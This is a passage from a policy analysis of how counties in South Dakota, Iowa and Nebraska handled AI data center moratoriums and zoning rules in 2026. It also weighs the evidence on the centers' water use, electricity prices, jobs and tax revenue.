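Two other commissioners, Tiffani Landeen and Betty Otten, at first supported the idea but wanted a pause of three to six months, according to Sioux Falls Simplified's *How Lincoln County is looking to get out ahead*. By the hearing on 24 February, Landeen had changed her mind. She said the county already limited data centers to a special type of district in planned growth areas or along Interstate 29, so a developer would need a full rezoning and a public review of a specific plan.

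Most speakers wanted the moratorium. One promised to campaign door to door against any commissioner who voted to advance a data center. Scott Sandal, who had recently visited two data centers, questioned what the moratorium would cover and said it wouldn't lower his taxes. Tea Weekly's *Proposed AI Data Center Moratorium fails at Lincoln County meeting* (2026) reported that nobody seconded Arends's motion. The board instead voted 3–2 to have its planning commission review the rules.

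Like Lancaster County in Nebraska, Lincoln County could rely on its power to refuse a rezoning. But the crowd seemed to want a promise that the board wouldn't approve one while it was still working on the rules, and a moratorium would have provided that.

Arends tried again later in the year, proposing at a joint meeting with the Sioux Falls city council to start work on a moratorium in the area around the city where the two governments share planning. The commissioners rejected that as well but agreed to a public meeting on hyperscale data centers on 27 October, according to Sioux Falls Simplified's *Meeting over moratorium*. A councilor suggested also inviting the commissioners of neighboring Minnehaha County. This could give nearby communities some of the voice that Sjaarda's bill would have required, if officials choose to listen.

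### Yankton County agrees to six months

By contrast, commissioners in Yankton County, on the Nebraska border, unanimously agreed in July to a six-month moratorium on large data center and cryptocurrency projects and planned to vote on the ordinance at their next meeting (Hayworth, 2026, *Yankton County in SD is latest Siouxland county with data center moratorium*). Residents had asked them to keep gathering information and to be wary of the environmental effects.

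SB 135 had taken effect a few weeks earlier, but the county probably could have imposed the pause without it. The moratoriums across the Missouri River may have influenced the county more. Hayworth counted at least 16 Nebraska counties that had one or were about to adopt one. A six-month pause is short enough to look like time to prepare rather than a ban, though it would end around the time the 2027 Legislature meets.

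A county can also regulate data centers without first adopting a moratorium. In February, McPherson County (2026), in northern South Dakota, drafted a zoning amendment with noise limits, fences and buffer yards for data centers.

### Tribal governments and local control

South Dakota's local control law, SB 135, protects the authority of counties, cities and other political subdivisions of the state, but it leaves out tribes. Because a tribe is a separate sovereign government, the law doesn't add to its powers or give it a say when a county approves a data center near its land.

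Joseph White Eyes of Honor the Earth, an Indigenous environmental group, called passing the law without consulting any tribal government "a slap in our face" (Thompson, 2026, *South Dakota passes ‘Data Center Bill of Rights for Citizens’*). In December 2025, the Oceti Sakowin Treaty Council, which represents the peoples known historically as the Great Sioux Nation, had passed a resolution against data centers in treaty territory. That territory is far larger than today's reservations and includes the Black Hills, where a developer plans a 2 MW data center that could grow to 10 MW. SB 135 wouldn't apply to the data center at 2 MW.

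State Senator Red Dawn Foster, whose district includes Oglala Lakota County, would have preferred a full moratorium but was grateful for the new law. She called the defeat of the tax exemption a "critical victory for taxpayers".

A tribe could approve of SB 135's water limits and still object that the state wrote them without consulting it. The Winnebago Tribe raised a similar objection in Salix. The water rules would have been a natural place to address that objection, for example by requiring operators to notify tribes with claims to the same water, not just local water providers.

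### The election and the 2027 session

The moratorium came up again in the fall campaign for a seat on the Public Utilities Commission. Frank Kloucek, the Democratic candidate, called for a one-year ban on new AI data centers and said the 2026 laws "lack any teeth". Don Haggar, his Republican opponent, called the proposal "reckless and pandering". He thought the new laws were the right foundation and that commissioners should give each case a fair hearing instead of deciding in advance (Haiar, 2026, *South Dakota utility regulator candidates clash over AI data center pause*).

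Kloucek had a point about the missing penalties. But he couldn't have imposed his ban from the office he wanted, because the commission doesn't approve data centers. He would have had to persuade the Legislature, which had just rejected two moratoriums. Haggar's promise to weigh each project was limited in the same way, since the commission would review only the power contracts and the related plants and lines.

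The research staff's memorandum gives lawmakers other options for 2027. It describes states that require data centers to post collateral or sign long contracts with minimum payments. A settlement in Ohio requires data centers to sign contracts for at least 12 years and pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve. A center that reserved 100 MW and used only 50 would still pay for 85. A similar rule would help address the largest weakness in SB 135, because a utility would collect money every month and wouldn't have to seek payment from a company that had already left.

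The dispute over data center tax incentives will probably return first. Phillips said he suspected he would be back in Pierre, and every legislative seat was on the ballot in November. Twenty-three Democratic candidates for the Legislature signed a pledge to oppose the incentives and support local control. Even if all 23 won, they would hold less than a quarter of the 105 seats. The outcome therefore depends mainly on Republicans, who split over the rebate in February.

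## Writing permanent rules during the pause

A moratorium is supposed to give a county time to write rules. In Iowa, staff usually study the subject and draft an ordinance, then the zoning commission holds a hearing and makes a recommendation. After that, the county publishes notice, and the board normally considers the ordinance at three meetings.

The time counties take to write permanent rules varies widely. Hitchcock County, Nebraska, took about six weeks in 2025. Jackson County, in eastern Iowa, adopted its pause in September 2024, according to its *Resolution Approving a Moratorium on Data Mining Facilities* (2024), and was still revising draft rules in August 2026.

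### Woodbury County's town halls

Woodbury County, Iowa, chose to hear from residents before drafting rules. The day before the supervisors adopted the moratorium, zoning coordinator Dan Priestley said the study would follow the approach the county took to solar farms, with public meetings, field visits and technical analysis, according to the Woodbury County Zoning Commission's June minutes (2026). For the solar rules, the Woodbury County Zoning Commission (2023) held two hearings in one month on whether to allow more large solar projects on farmland.

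On 27 July the commission scheduled town halls in Sloan, Moville and Salix. More than 140 people attended the Moville meeting on 21 September, and many opposed data centers (Hayworth, *Substantial opposition to data centers voiced in Woodbury County zoning meeting*, 2026). The commission plans to advise the supervisors in 2027 (Siouxland Public Media, *First Woodbury County town hall meeting concerning data centers takes place Monday*, 2026).

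At the July meeting, Supervisor Kent Carper asked about conflicts of interest. Commissioner Steve Corey answered that he owned land about two miles from a possible data center site and would stay neutral. His promise is hard to reconcile with his earlier actions, since he had helped organize the meeting in the Salix park and presented a petition against the project. The commission only gives advice, and its rules won't cover the Salix site unless the county wins its lawsuit. But a developer could use Corey's vote to argue that the county acted in bad faith, so he would do better to abstain from the final recommendation.

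Staff prepared a preliminary report of more than 100 pages for the Woodbury County Zoning Commission (2026). It begins with the county's comprehensive plan, because Iowa law requires county zoning to follow one. Woodbury's plan doesn't discuss data centers, but it favors compact growth, and 87% of the residents who answered a survey for it wanted to preserve farmland. Staff concluded that data centers belong in the General Industrial zoning district.

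That could be a tight limit, because the plan highlights two industrial sites south of Sergeant Bluff of about 117 acres each, and the Salix site is nearly eight times as large as either. A developer who wanted that much land would probably have to ask the county supervisors to rezone farmland, so they would still have to make the hardest decision themselves.

The staff report also lists ten headings for a possible ordinance, including setbacks, noise, water and the cost of removing an abandoned data center. The headings include questions for the commission, such as whether to ban private wells for cooling and whether to notify every property owner within a mile, but no proposed noise limits or setback distances. There was no known draft ordinance by early December.

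The schedule is workable but tight. Linn County took 29 days to move its ordinance from the planning commission hearing to the supervisors' final vote. At that pace, Woodbury's commission would have to hold its hearing by about 25 May 2027 to have rules in place when the moratorium ends on 23 June.

### What Linn County's ordinance requires

Linn County, which includes Cedar Rapids, probably has the most detailed data center ordinance in Iowa. Google told the county supervisors in October 2025 that it was planning a six-building campus near the Duane Arnold nuclear plant, outside Palo. County staff consulted officials in Loudoun County, Virginia, which has 198 data centers and allowed nearly all of them before it required special permits, according to Inside Climate News' *Facing Its Third Data Center, an Iowa County Rolls Out Extensive Zoning*. The supervisors unanimously adopted the ordinance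 on 18 February 2026.

The ordinance creates a zoning district, EU-3, only for large data centers. A data center counts as large if it has more than 20 MW of electrical capacity or uses an average of more than 50 gallons of water a minute (72,000 gallons a day) over a year. The county counts all the buildings on a campus together, so a developer can't stay under the limits by building in phases. In southeast Iowa, Jefferson County's *Draft Data Center Ordinance* addresses a similar problem by applying its rules before a smaller data center expands past that county's threshold.

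A large data center has to go through these steps:

1. **Before the first zoning hearing,** the developer holds its own public meeting.
2. **With the rezoning application,** the developer submits a site plan and a study by a qualified professional showing that there is enough water without undue harm to existing users. It also negotiates an economic development agreement, which must set up a community fund.
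3. **Before a building permit,** the developer signs an agreement with the county on monitoring and reporting its water use. The electric utility confirms in writing that it can supply the project.
4. **After construction,** an engineer checks the noise, and checks it again every five years at the operator's expense.

These details come mainly from the January draft in Linn County Planning and Development's *Chapter 107 Unified Development Code (UDC) Text Amendments* (2026). Before the final vote, the supervisors added the public meeting, a lighting plan, a waste plan and a role for the state Department of Natural Resources in the water agreement, according to Corridor Business Journal's *Linn County data center ordinance gets final approval*. None of the reported changes affected the distances or noise limits below.

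| Rule | Homes on land zoned residential | Farmhouses on land zoned agricultural |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum distance | 1,000 feet from the nearest data center building to the home's property line | 200 feet from the data center to the property line |
| Average noise over an hour, measured at the house | 55 dBA or 65 dBC | 65 dBA or 75 dBC |

The dBA and dBC scales both measure noise in decibels. The dBA scale gives less weight to low-pitched sounds, as human ears do, while dBC picks up more of the low hum that cooling equipment can make. A data center has to meet both limits. Most people hear a 10-decibel increase as roughly a doubling in loudness.

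The ordinance therefore gives the least protection to the people most likely to live next to a rural data center. A farm family could have one 200 feet from its fence, with noise about twice as loud as the county allows at a house in a subdivision. A draft in Adair County, in southwest Iowa, handles distance better because it would require 1,200 feet between a data center and any occupied residence, whatever the zoning.

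Linn's water rules have a different weakness. The state issues permits for wells and river water and penalizes companies that violate them, so the county can collect data but do little about what it finds. The study is still worth requiring because state officials said they would use the data in their permit decisions, and Inside Climate News reported that Iowa generally lacks good local water data.

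The January draft also did not require closed data centers to be removed. Supervisor Brandy Meisheid raised the problem before the final vote, noting that one developer, QTS, had said its buildings might last 20 years.

### Why Linn County paused anyway

Four and a half months after adopting these rules, Linn's supervisors voted 2–1 to stop accepting applications to rezone land into the new district until 1 January 2028. Nobody had applied yet. Meisheid, who proposed the moratorium, said the situation had changed since February. She counted about 3,500 acres tied to data centers in the county, including land inside cities, and up to 12 buildings in Cedar Rapids and six more near Palo. "We cannot move forward without knowing what our community can sustain," she told the board, according to Corridor Business Journal.

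The moratorium's length was based on an engineering firm's estimate that a regional water study would take about 17 months. Meisheid also wanted to use the time to update the county's 2013 comprehensive plan, seek a state law to protect other customers from data centers' power costs, and perhaps require closed-loop cooling.

Kirsten Running-Marquardt, the board's chair, voted with her. She objected to a 720 MW gas plant that the utility Alliant Energy wanted to build in the west of the county, and said a project linked to Google could take 10 to 12 million gallons of water a day from the Cedar River.

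Sami Scheetz voted against the pause. He said the county had spent eight months and hired three consultants to write the ordinance, and would be "suspending an ordinance before we have ever tested it". The ordinance already required a water study and let the board reject any rezoning. He also warned that the pause would push developers into cities with weaker rules, as had begun to happen when Google asked to have its site annexed into Palo. Scheetz tried to send the proposal to the planning commission for a hearing, because it had appeared on the agenda only 24 hours earlier, and then to cut the pause to nine months, but both attempts failed.

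Meisheid made the stronger of the two arguments for the pause. The water study in the ordinance covers one applicant's project, and the ordinance doesn't limit how many projects the county will accept. Jon Lee, who lives near the proposed gas plant, described the gap: "Rules say how to build one." A regional study could help the board decide how many projects the rivers and wells can support.

Running-Marquardt's reasons fit the moratorium less well. She said Alliant told her the gas plant would power data centers in Cedar Rapids, where the county's pause doesn't apply. The pause doesn't stop the gas plant either.

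Scheetz was right that the board could have refused rezonings one at a time while it waited for the study. That would have kept the ordinance in use, but each applicant would have paid for studies and attended hearings with little chance of approval. By pausing, the board was at least honest with applicants about their chances. Scheetz's point about cities is harder to answer, and a shorter pause would have reduced the risk he raised.

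The vote suggests that having rules in place doesn't always end pauses. Seward County, Nebraska's moratorium ends automatically when the new rules take effect, but such a clause doesn't stop a board from adopting another moratorium. Linn County's pause could also last longer than planned, because the board set no timetable for the work and one of its goals depends on the Iowa Legislature.

Meisheid's first version would have exempted data centers linked to nuclear or large solar plants. She said the Duane Arnold nuclear plant couldn't reopen without money from data centers. The county's planning director, Charlie Nichols, warned that a moratorium had to apply to the whole district to be legally defensible, and the board voted unanimously to remove the exemption. Three weeks later, Iowa Public Radio reported that the county was considering an exception for Google, whose plans had led the county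 to write its data center rules.

### Madison County writes rules without a pause

Madison County, in northeast Nebraska, went straight to permanent rules in May 2026 by requiring a special permit for data centers. Lincoln County, around North Platte, rejected a moratorium. Its commissioners then voted on 20 July to require public input and board approval before anyone can build a data center in the county's rural areas, and ratified the vote a week later, according to *County Board shuts down risk of data centers evading permits* (Von Kampen, 2026).

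A county can require a permit more quickly than it can pass a moratorium, and without telling businesses to stay away. The requirement also closes the most dangerous gap, since a developer could otherwise build without asking the board at all. But it isn't enough on its own in Nebraska, because LB663 makes an application hard to refuse if the county has no limits on noise or water use.

A Nebraska county could instead copy Linn County's special district. A developer would then need a rezoning, and LB663's deadlines don't apply to rezonings. Alternatively, the county could adopt the permit requirement immediately and pause applications while it adds standards.

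### Can small counties do this work?

The Nebraska Association of County Officials has started a working group to develop a land use permitting toolkit, Nebraska Public Media reported in July. There was no sign of a finished toolkit by early December. Iowa officials can use the University of Iowa's *Iowa Data Center Decision Tool*, a list of questions to answer before meeting a developer. Depending on the answers, it points them toward zoning changes, road agreements, outside technical review or a moratorium.

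Linn County has about 230,000 people, a planning department and a sustainability director who used to be a geologist, while Adair County has fewer than 7,500 people. Small counties can save a lot of work by borrowing rules from other counties. Jackson County's commissioners borrowed Linn's idea of a 5-decibel penalty for a steady hum, according to the Jackson County Zoning Commission's *Zoning Commission Minutes* (2025). They also favored going further than Linn by requiring closed-loop or air cooling, with narrow exceptions.

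Checking applications and enforcing the rules could cost more than writing them. Cindy Boland, a labor organizer, told Linn's supervisors that the county health department couldn't afford $28,000 to monitor the air. If Linn can't afford that, a county of 7,000 people will struggle to hire a hydrologist to check a developer's water study. The sensible answer is to make applicants pay for an expert the county chooses. Help with drafting does little for the ten Nebraska counties that would probably have to set up zoning first.

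### Pauses that ended or changed by December 2026

Of the three states' counties that first adopted a pause in 2026, none is known to have replaced it with permanent rules by early December. Hitchcock County, which finished its rules in 2025, remains the clearest example of a county using a pause to write permanent rules.

Other counties gave themselves more time. Gage County, Nebraska, replaced its eight-month pause with a 12-month one. Clayton County, in northeast Iowa, extended its pause to the end of 2026 and drafted an ordinance. After a hearing, its planning commission voted unanimously to revise the draft. Some residents wanted to keep the moratorium indefinitely and others wanted a ban, according to *Concerns voiced at Clayton County data center ordinance public hearing*. Opponents of a ban feared that the county would lose in court. An indefinite moratorium would carry much the same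 risk, since it would no longer be a temporary pause for writing rules.

Johnson County, Iowa, had until 8 November to write permanent rules. Its one-year pause covered rezonings, site plans and building permits, according to Woolard's (2025) *Johnson County Board of Supervisors to consider data center moratorium*. The Gazette reported that staff were working to finish an ordinance before the deadline and that the county was also looking at nondisclosure agreements. It isn't known whether the supervisors adopted the ordinance or extended the pause. The outcome is also unknown in Red Willow and Custer counties, Nebraska, where pauses were due to end in September. If those boards did nothing, developers can apply again under the counties' previous rules.

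Many more deadlines fall in the first half of 2027. Marshall County's six-month pause ends in late March, Otoe County's can last until May, and those in Plymouth and Woodbury counties end a week apart in June. Lancaster County's 13-member task force has an earlier target of recommending rules by the end of 2026, according to *Lancaster County creates data center task force* (Breen, 2026).

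## The evidence on water, electricity, jobs and taxes

Counties writing permanent rules have to decide which claims from the hearings justify a rule. The evidence is strong for some, such as the number of permanent jobs, but researchers can only estimate other effects, such as how a 1,000 MW data center would change electric bills.

### Two ways to cool a data center

The amount of water a data center uses depends largely on how it gets rid of heat. In evaporative cooling, hot air passes over wet surfaces and the water cools it by evaporating, so the operator has to keep adding more. In a closed loop, the same water or coolant carries heat from the computers to a chiller, then returns to collect more. In Flatwater Free Press' *Data centers can guzzle serious water*, Pete Marin, who runs the data center company T5, said some of his company's loops have never needed refilling.

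Closed loops save water but use more electricity, because chillers do the cooling that evaporation would otherwise do. A draft memorandum by the South Dakota Legislature's research staff puts the increase at more than 20%. Ben Townsend, Google's head of infrastructure and sustainability, said in Government Technology's *Google Commits to Water Conservation Around Its Data Centers* that cooling with water instead of air cuts a data center's energy use by about 10%, and by as much as 20% on the hottest days. That means air cooling takes about 11% more energy most of the time and up to 25% more in extreme heat. The staff's figure may therefore be too high for a whole year but about right for a hot afternoon, when the grid has the least spare capacity.

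For a 1,000 MW data center, 20% is 200 MW, which is more than Meta's entire Sarpy County site uses. The power plant that supplies the extra electricity may need water too.

### How much water Google and Meta use

Google's data center in Council Bluffs, Iowa, across the Missouri River from Omaha, consumed 1.3 billion gallons of water in 2025, more than any other Google site. The South Dakota memorandum gives a lower figure, about 980 million gallons a year, and equates it with the yearly use of four million households, which is about 400 times too many.

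Quartz (2026) reported that 7 billion gallons is roughly what 70,000 American households use in a year, or about 100,000 gallons each. At that rate, 980 million gallons would supply 9,800 households for a year. Four million households would use 400 billion gallons in a year, or 1.1 billion in a day, so the comparison in the memorandum probably referred originally to a single day's use.

The Council Bluffs site actually consumed about 3.6 million gallons a day in 2025, as much as 13,000 households use. Consumed water doesn't go back to the local supply, whereas households return much of what they use through the sewer.

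| Data center | Year | Gallons taken in | Gallons consumed | Households using as much as it consumed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Council Bluffs | 2024 | 1.4 billion | Just over 1 billion | About 10,000 | Government Technology |
| Google, Council Bluffs | 2025 | Not stated | 1.3 billion | 13,000 | Flatwater Free Press |
| Google, Papillion | 2024 | 532 million | 417 million | 4,200 | Government Technology |
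| Google, all Nebraska sites | 2025 | Not stated | 732 million | 7,300 | Flatwater Free Press |
| Meta, Sarpy County | 2020–2024 | 27 to 38 million a year | Not reported | – | Flatwater Free Press |

Council Bluffs is close to a worst case for water use. In 2025, Google's data center there consumed about eight times the 450,000 gallons a day that an earlier Trellis article reported for the average Google data center. Google's Papillion center and Meta's site are both in Sarpy County, but Google's took in at least 14 times as much water. Meta uses a mix of evaporative and closed-loop cooling. The two sites may differ in other ways, but the gap is wide enough that a county can't predict a project's water use from its size alone.

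Counties can also use these figures to check other claims. Linn County supervisor Kirsten Running-Marquardt gave a figure of 10 to 12 million gallons a day for a project linked to Google, about three times what Council Bluffs consumed. Her figure may be right if it includes water that would return to the river, so the county should ask how much would.

The best argument that these amounts are small is a comparison with farming. Anthony Schutz, a law professor at the University of Nebraska–Lincoln, told Flatwater Free Press that Google's Nebraska sites consumed about as much water as it takes to irrigate 2,500 to 3,500 acres of corn. That is less than 0.04 percent of the 9.1 million acres irrigated in Nebraska.

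That is reassuring for the state but not necessarily for someone with a well next to a data center. If a data center on the 900-acre Salix site used as much water as the one in Council Bluffs, it would use about 1.4 million gallons an acre, five to seven times as much per acre as Schutz's cornfields. Chad Small, the union representative, said in Salix that data centers have plenty of water and "won't need to drill holes for aquifers," according to Iowa Public Radio. But two months later, Google still hadn't settled how much water it would need there.

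### Where groundwater is scarce

Gage County residents' worry about water is one of the better supported. Kyle Hauschild, who manages the Nemaha Natural Resources District, told Flatwater Free Press that there might not be enough water under the land Tenaska optioned in the county for a data center and a gas plant. Schutz said that groundwater is variable east of Seward County and much more plentiful to the west. Gage, Lancaster, Cass and Otoe counties are all in the eastern area.

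A large aquifer doesn't guarantee water for new users. In parts of Nebraska, existing users already account for the whole supply, so a new user generally has to wait until an older one stops. Irrigation makes up about 99% of the state's water consumption. A data center company could buy irrigated fields and stop watering them, which would protect the aquifer but take more land out of farming.

Omaha is in a much better position. Its water utility can supply 320 million gallons a day and its customers use an average of 98 million, so another data center like the one in Council Bluffs would use less than 2% of the spare capacity. Google argues that evaporative cooling can be better for the environment where water isn't scarce, because it saves electricity, according to Axios' *Google pushes water standards amid data center backlash* (2026). That seems right for Omaha.

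Jonathan Koomey, who has studied data centers since the 1990s, opposes banning evaporative cooling outright. He told Flatwater Free Press that a ban could increase the industry's electricity use and even its total water use. The extra water would usually be used at a power plant elsewhere, so a ban would still help the data center's neighbors. But a private plant covered by LB1261 would be beside its data center, so in Gage County both could depend on the same groundwater. A rule requiring closed-loop cooling there should also limit the power plant's water use.

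Counties should also ask for a data center's total water use for the year and its maximum for a single day. John Hay, an energy educator at the university, said water managers want both figures. The daily maximum matters because evaporative cooling needs the most water in hot weather, when farmers are also irrigating.

Google also pays for projects that save or restore water. In its *2026 Environmental Report* (2026), it put the total for 2025 at 7.7 billion gallons, or about 78% of the fresh water it consumed worldwide. One such project is a $3 million grant for leak sensors in Omaha, which the city's utility thinks could save up to a billion gallons a year. That is more than Google's Nebraska data centers combined consumed in 2025. The savings would benefit Omaha but would not replenish wells in Gage County.

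### Do data centers raise household electric bills?

John Hansen of the Nebraska Farmers Union told KXCV that people were upset about how such large users of electricity might affect existing customers. The best evidence for his worry comes from PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states, mostly in the mid-Atlantic and parts of the Midwest. Its power supply costs rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion in one year, and data centers accounted for nearly two-thirds of the increase, according to Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects*. The World Resources Institute reported that PJM's independent market monitor blamed new data centers for most of the rise in auction prices for future supply.

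Iowa and Nebraska aren't in PJM, and the national evidence through 2025 is different. According to the South Dakota memorandum, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that electricity rates rose between 2019 and 2025 mainly because utilities were replacing aging equipment and making the grid more resilient. They didn't identify data centers as a major cause, and some states where data centers grew quickly had lower rates.

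*The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* (Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and Simon Guevara, 2026) reported that electricity prices in Iowa and Nebraska fell between 2019 and 2025 after adjusting for inflation. Residents who said they were paying more were also right, because residential prices rose in dollars in every state. Iowa already had dozens of data centers, but they didn't push its prices up faster than inflation.

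In *Factors influencing recent trends in retail electricity prices in the United States*, Wiser, O'Shaughnessy and their Berkeley colleagues found that average prices tended to rise less in states where electricity sales grew more. That doesn't prove that new customers lower prices, because data center companies may choose states where they expect power to stay cheap.

Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, tried to get around this problem with a 1947 map of planned interstate highways. Data centers need fiber-optic cables, which tend to follow the interstates, and the mapmakers did not have today's electric rates in mind. The economists used each state's planned highway mileage to predict where data centers would go, adjusted for population and economic output, and then looked at what happened to rates.

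The study estimated that doubling a state's data center capacity lowered residential electric rates by 3.5%, with a range of 1.4% to 12.1%. The estimated effect was half as large for 2019 to 2024 alone, and a simpler comparison within states found almost none. The method also assumes that, after the study's adjustments, the highway plan affects electric rates only through data centers, which is hard to prove. The study is therefore better evidence that data centers didn't raise average rates through 2024 than that they lowered them.

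### How a large customer can lower bills, then raise them

New customers can lower rates because much of an electric bill pays for fixed costs such as power lines. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $100 million a year and sells 1 billion kilowatt-hours. Each kilowatt-hour has to cover 10 cents of those costs. A data center then buys another 250 million kilowatt-hours, and the utility spends $15 million a year on new equipment to serve it. The fixed cost per kilowatt-hour falls to 9.2 cents, which lowers rates for all customers.

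If the new equipment costs $40 million a year instead, the figure rises to 11.2 cents. Gas turbines and transformers are in short supply, which makes the higher cost more likely now than it was before 2024. The equipment can last 30 years, and the data center may close before then. If it does, the remaining customers have to pay 11.5 cents, even with the cheaper equipment. Utilities call equipment like this a stranded asset.

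The cost rules in LB1261 and South Dakota's Senate Bill 135 deal with this kind of cost, as does MidAmerican's promise that its customer in Salix would pay "the full cost of infrastructure." But a large new customer can also raise the wholesale price that a utility pays for its other customers' electricity.

*Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) modeled 371 planned data center projects in Texas. In one representative case, the projects raised household costs by 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour, or about $180 a year for a home that uses 11,000 kilowatt-hours. Higher wholesale prices caused 68% of the increase, and transmission charges caused the rest. When the model allowed new gas plants near the data centers, the increase fell to 0.92 cents, or about $100 a year.

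That result supports DeKay's argument for letting large customers bring their own power plants. It also means a data center could pay for every wire and substation it needs and still make its neighbors' electricity more expensive. The Texas numbers don't apply directly to Nebraska, where public utilities own many of their power plants and so depend less on market prices.

Recent years may also be a poor guide to future electricity prices. Residential prices nationwide rose more than twice as fast as inflation in 2025, after roughly keeping pace with it from 2019 to 2024. Rivera Rivota and colleagues attribute the change to several regional causes, not just growing demand, but they warn that households could end up paying if data centers grow faster than the grid. Ryan Wiser of the Berkeley lab subtitled his December 2025 presentation, *Impact of Data Center Load Growth on Retail Electricity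 Prices*, "It could go either way ..."

Existing data centers don't seem to have raised rates in Iowa or Nebraska, but neither state has a record of a single customer using anything like 1,000 to 3,000 MW. Hansen's worry is reasonable for a project of that size, though county boards can do little about it.

### How many permanent jobs?

Small called the jobs at data centers "great jobs" with benefits and a pension. Mike Gage of the Nebraska AFL-CIO told Weissert and Bryan that a data center built decades ago in Council Bluffs still employs about 60 people. His example is good evidence that the jobs can last, but 60 is few for such an expensive building. One study cited in the South Dakota memorandum found that hyperscale data centers generally have fewer than 150 full-time employees.

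A count of employees leaves out jobs at other local businesses. To measure the wider effect, economists Dany Bahar and Greg Wright compared places that got a large data center with places where a developer announced one and then canceled it. This is fairer than a comparison with all other counties, because developers tend to choose places that are already growing. Brookings reported that a first large data center raised employment in data processing by 56% over a decade. The total gain in a typical county was roughly 100 to 200 jobs, and wages didn't change.

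Other researchers have found both larger and smaller effects on jobs. *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States* (2026) cites studies that found increases of 3.5% to 5% in a county's private employment, or 350 to 500 jobs in a county with 10,000 private jobs. Michael Hicks, an economist at Ball State University, found no net job growth from data centers in Texas, according to Dakota Free Press' *Rhoden Signs Data Center Regs* (2026).

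Bahar and Wright's estimate is probably the best of these for a county board to use, because they accounted most directly for how developers choose sites. But they had only 52 canceled projects for comparison, and they have already revised their results once. A gain of 100 to 200 jobs would be enormous for Salix if the workers lived there, but many would probably commute from Sioux City.

Construction employs far more people, but only for a few years. Oracle expects its $165 billion complex in New Mexico to create more than 7,000 construction jobs and 1,500 permanent ones, or $110 million per permanent job. Opponents say these construction jobs are temporary and may go to people from other states. But nearly every job is temporary for a union electrician, and several data centers in a row could mean years of work close to home. The prospect of steady work explains why the unions came to the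 hearings, but it is a weak argument for a county that expects only one project.

### What local governments collect

Tax revenue is a better argument than jobs for allowing a data center in a rural county, because the property is so valuable and its few employees add little demand for schools and other services. According to *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States*, property taxes from data centers sometimes cover a large share of local budgets and let officials lower tax rates. Even a much smaller operation, such as the bitcoin mine north of Pierre, can be a large taxpayer in its school district.

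The Salix council can't reliably estimate a tax bill until Google decides what to build. But property tax bills are public records, so the council could look up what Google pays in Council Bluffs. A Nebraska county could do the same with Meta's site in Sarpy County. A new project's bill might be higher, because Governor Pillen's July order ended the state tax break on equipment for new applicants, and servers can be worth more than the building that houses them. Servers also lose value quickly, so later payments could be smaller than the first year's.

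A state may lose money on a data center even when the county gains. Virginia's sales tax exemption for data centers cost the state an estimated $1.6 billion in fiscal year 2025, Brookings reported. Whether such tax breaks are necessary depends on the kind of company. State incentives came to about 2% of construction investment in counties with hyperscale centers, which companies such as Google and Meta build for themselves, compared with 62% in counties where developers build data centers to rent out.

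This helps explain the disagreement over whether data centers need tax breaks. Nebraska State Senator Mike Jacobson doubts that they do, and he is probably right about Google. Applied Digital, which builds data centers for other companies to use, had more reason to drop its South Dakota project when lawmakers rejected the tax exemption.

### Did federal tax rules cause the boom?

Woodbury County Supervisor Dan Bittinger blamed the data center boom on the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the tax law President Trump signed in July 2025. He said the law had sped up construction by letting companies deduct the cost of equipment quickly. "I don't think we would be having this conversation if there weren't tax credits," he told the board.

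The rule he described is a deduction, not a credit. A company that buys $1 billion of servers can deduct the whole amount in the first year, which saves it $210 million at the 21% corporate tax rate. If it had to spread the deduction evenly over five years, it would save the same total, but at $42 million a year. Getting the money sooner is worth about $29 million at 8% interest, or 3% of the price of the servers.

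The boom also began before the law. Spending on data center construction rose from $1.8 billion in 2014 to $28.3 billion in 2024, according to *The Infrastructure Equation* (2026), and Watten and colleagues found that capacity grew 3.5 times between 2019 and 2024. An earlier federal law also allowed fast deductions, but they became less generous in 2023 and 2024, as AI companies were expanding.

Bittinger was right that federal taxpayers help pay for the equipment, and a 3% discount on billions of dollars of servers may have made some projects larger or earlier. But demand for AI would probably have brought developers to Iowa without the discount.

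### Noise, farmland and secrecy

Janet Yanak, the Salix neighbor, told the Woodbury supervisors that the sound and vibration never stopped at a large data center she had visited near Omaha, and that this was bad for people's mental and physical health. A constant hum is plausible because cooling equipment runs day and night, but one visit can't establish a health effect. A county could check the noise by measuring both dBA and dBC at several distances from an operating center. Backup generators are a separate problem because many burn diesel, which produces fine particles and nitrogen oxides that can harm the heart and lungs.

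People also worried about property values. Bahar and Wright found that home prices rose 2% to 5% after a local market got its first large data center. That is an average for the whole market, so homes near the data center could still have lost value.

The farmland argument is stronger locally than nationally. The land Tenaska had under option in May equaled only about 0.05% of Nebraska's irrigated acreage, and data centers on that scale don't threaten the food supply. Judy Stroy, the Cass County farmer, told Weissert and Bryan that "our food source is in trouble." The greater risk is to a neighbor who rents some of those fields. Losing them could threaten the farm, and offers of $40,000 an acre would make replacement land hard to afford.

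Secrecy agreements can hide how much water and power a project would use, which makes the other claims harder to test. Disclosure also varies among companies. Google reports both the water it takes in and the water it consumes, Meta reports only what it takes in, and Koomey described the AI company xAI as less transparent. A county can address this without banning early confidential talks. If its rules require water and power figures in an application, it can refuse to treat the application as complete until the developer has made those figures public.

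### Do temporary pauses drive investment away?

Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, argued that a state with a moratorium may lose investment, well-paid jobs and tax revenue, according to Commercial Property Executive's *How Significant Is the Backlash Against Data Centers?*. Truth on the Market's *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (2026) argues that people will still want cloud computing and AI after a government blocks a data center, so the building "simply goes elsewhere." *Bans and Moratoriums*, from the AI Now Institute, a critic of the industry, also warns that developers may respond to restrictions by moving to nearby states with weaker ones.

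This is a good argument against a long or permanent ban if a county wants data centers. A 12-month pause is different because a developer can wait it out. Tenaska's Eli Waring, who warned about the signal a pause sends, didn't name a company that had left because of one.

The national totals don't settle the question either. Sultana and Ahmed (2026), in *Beyond PUE*, cite an estimate that local opposition contributed to the delay or cancellation of $156 billion of projects in 2025. *The Infrastructure Equation* cites a total of $98 billion for blocked or delayed projects, from a report on the second quarter of that year. The two totals may overlap. Both also count delayed projects the same as cancelled ones, and they cover opposition of every kind, including lawsuits and rejected rezonings.

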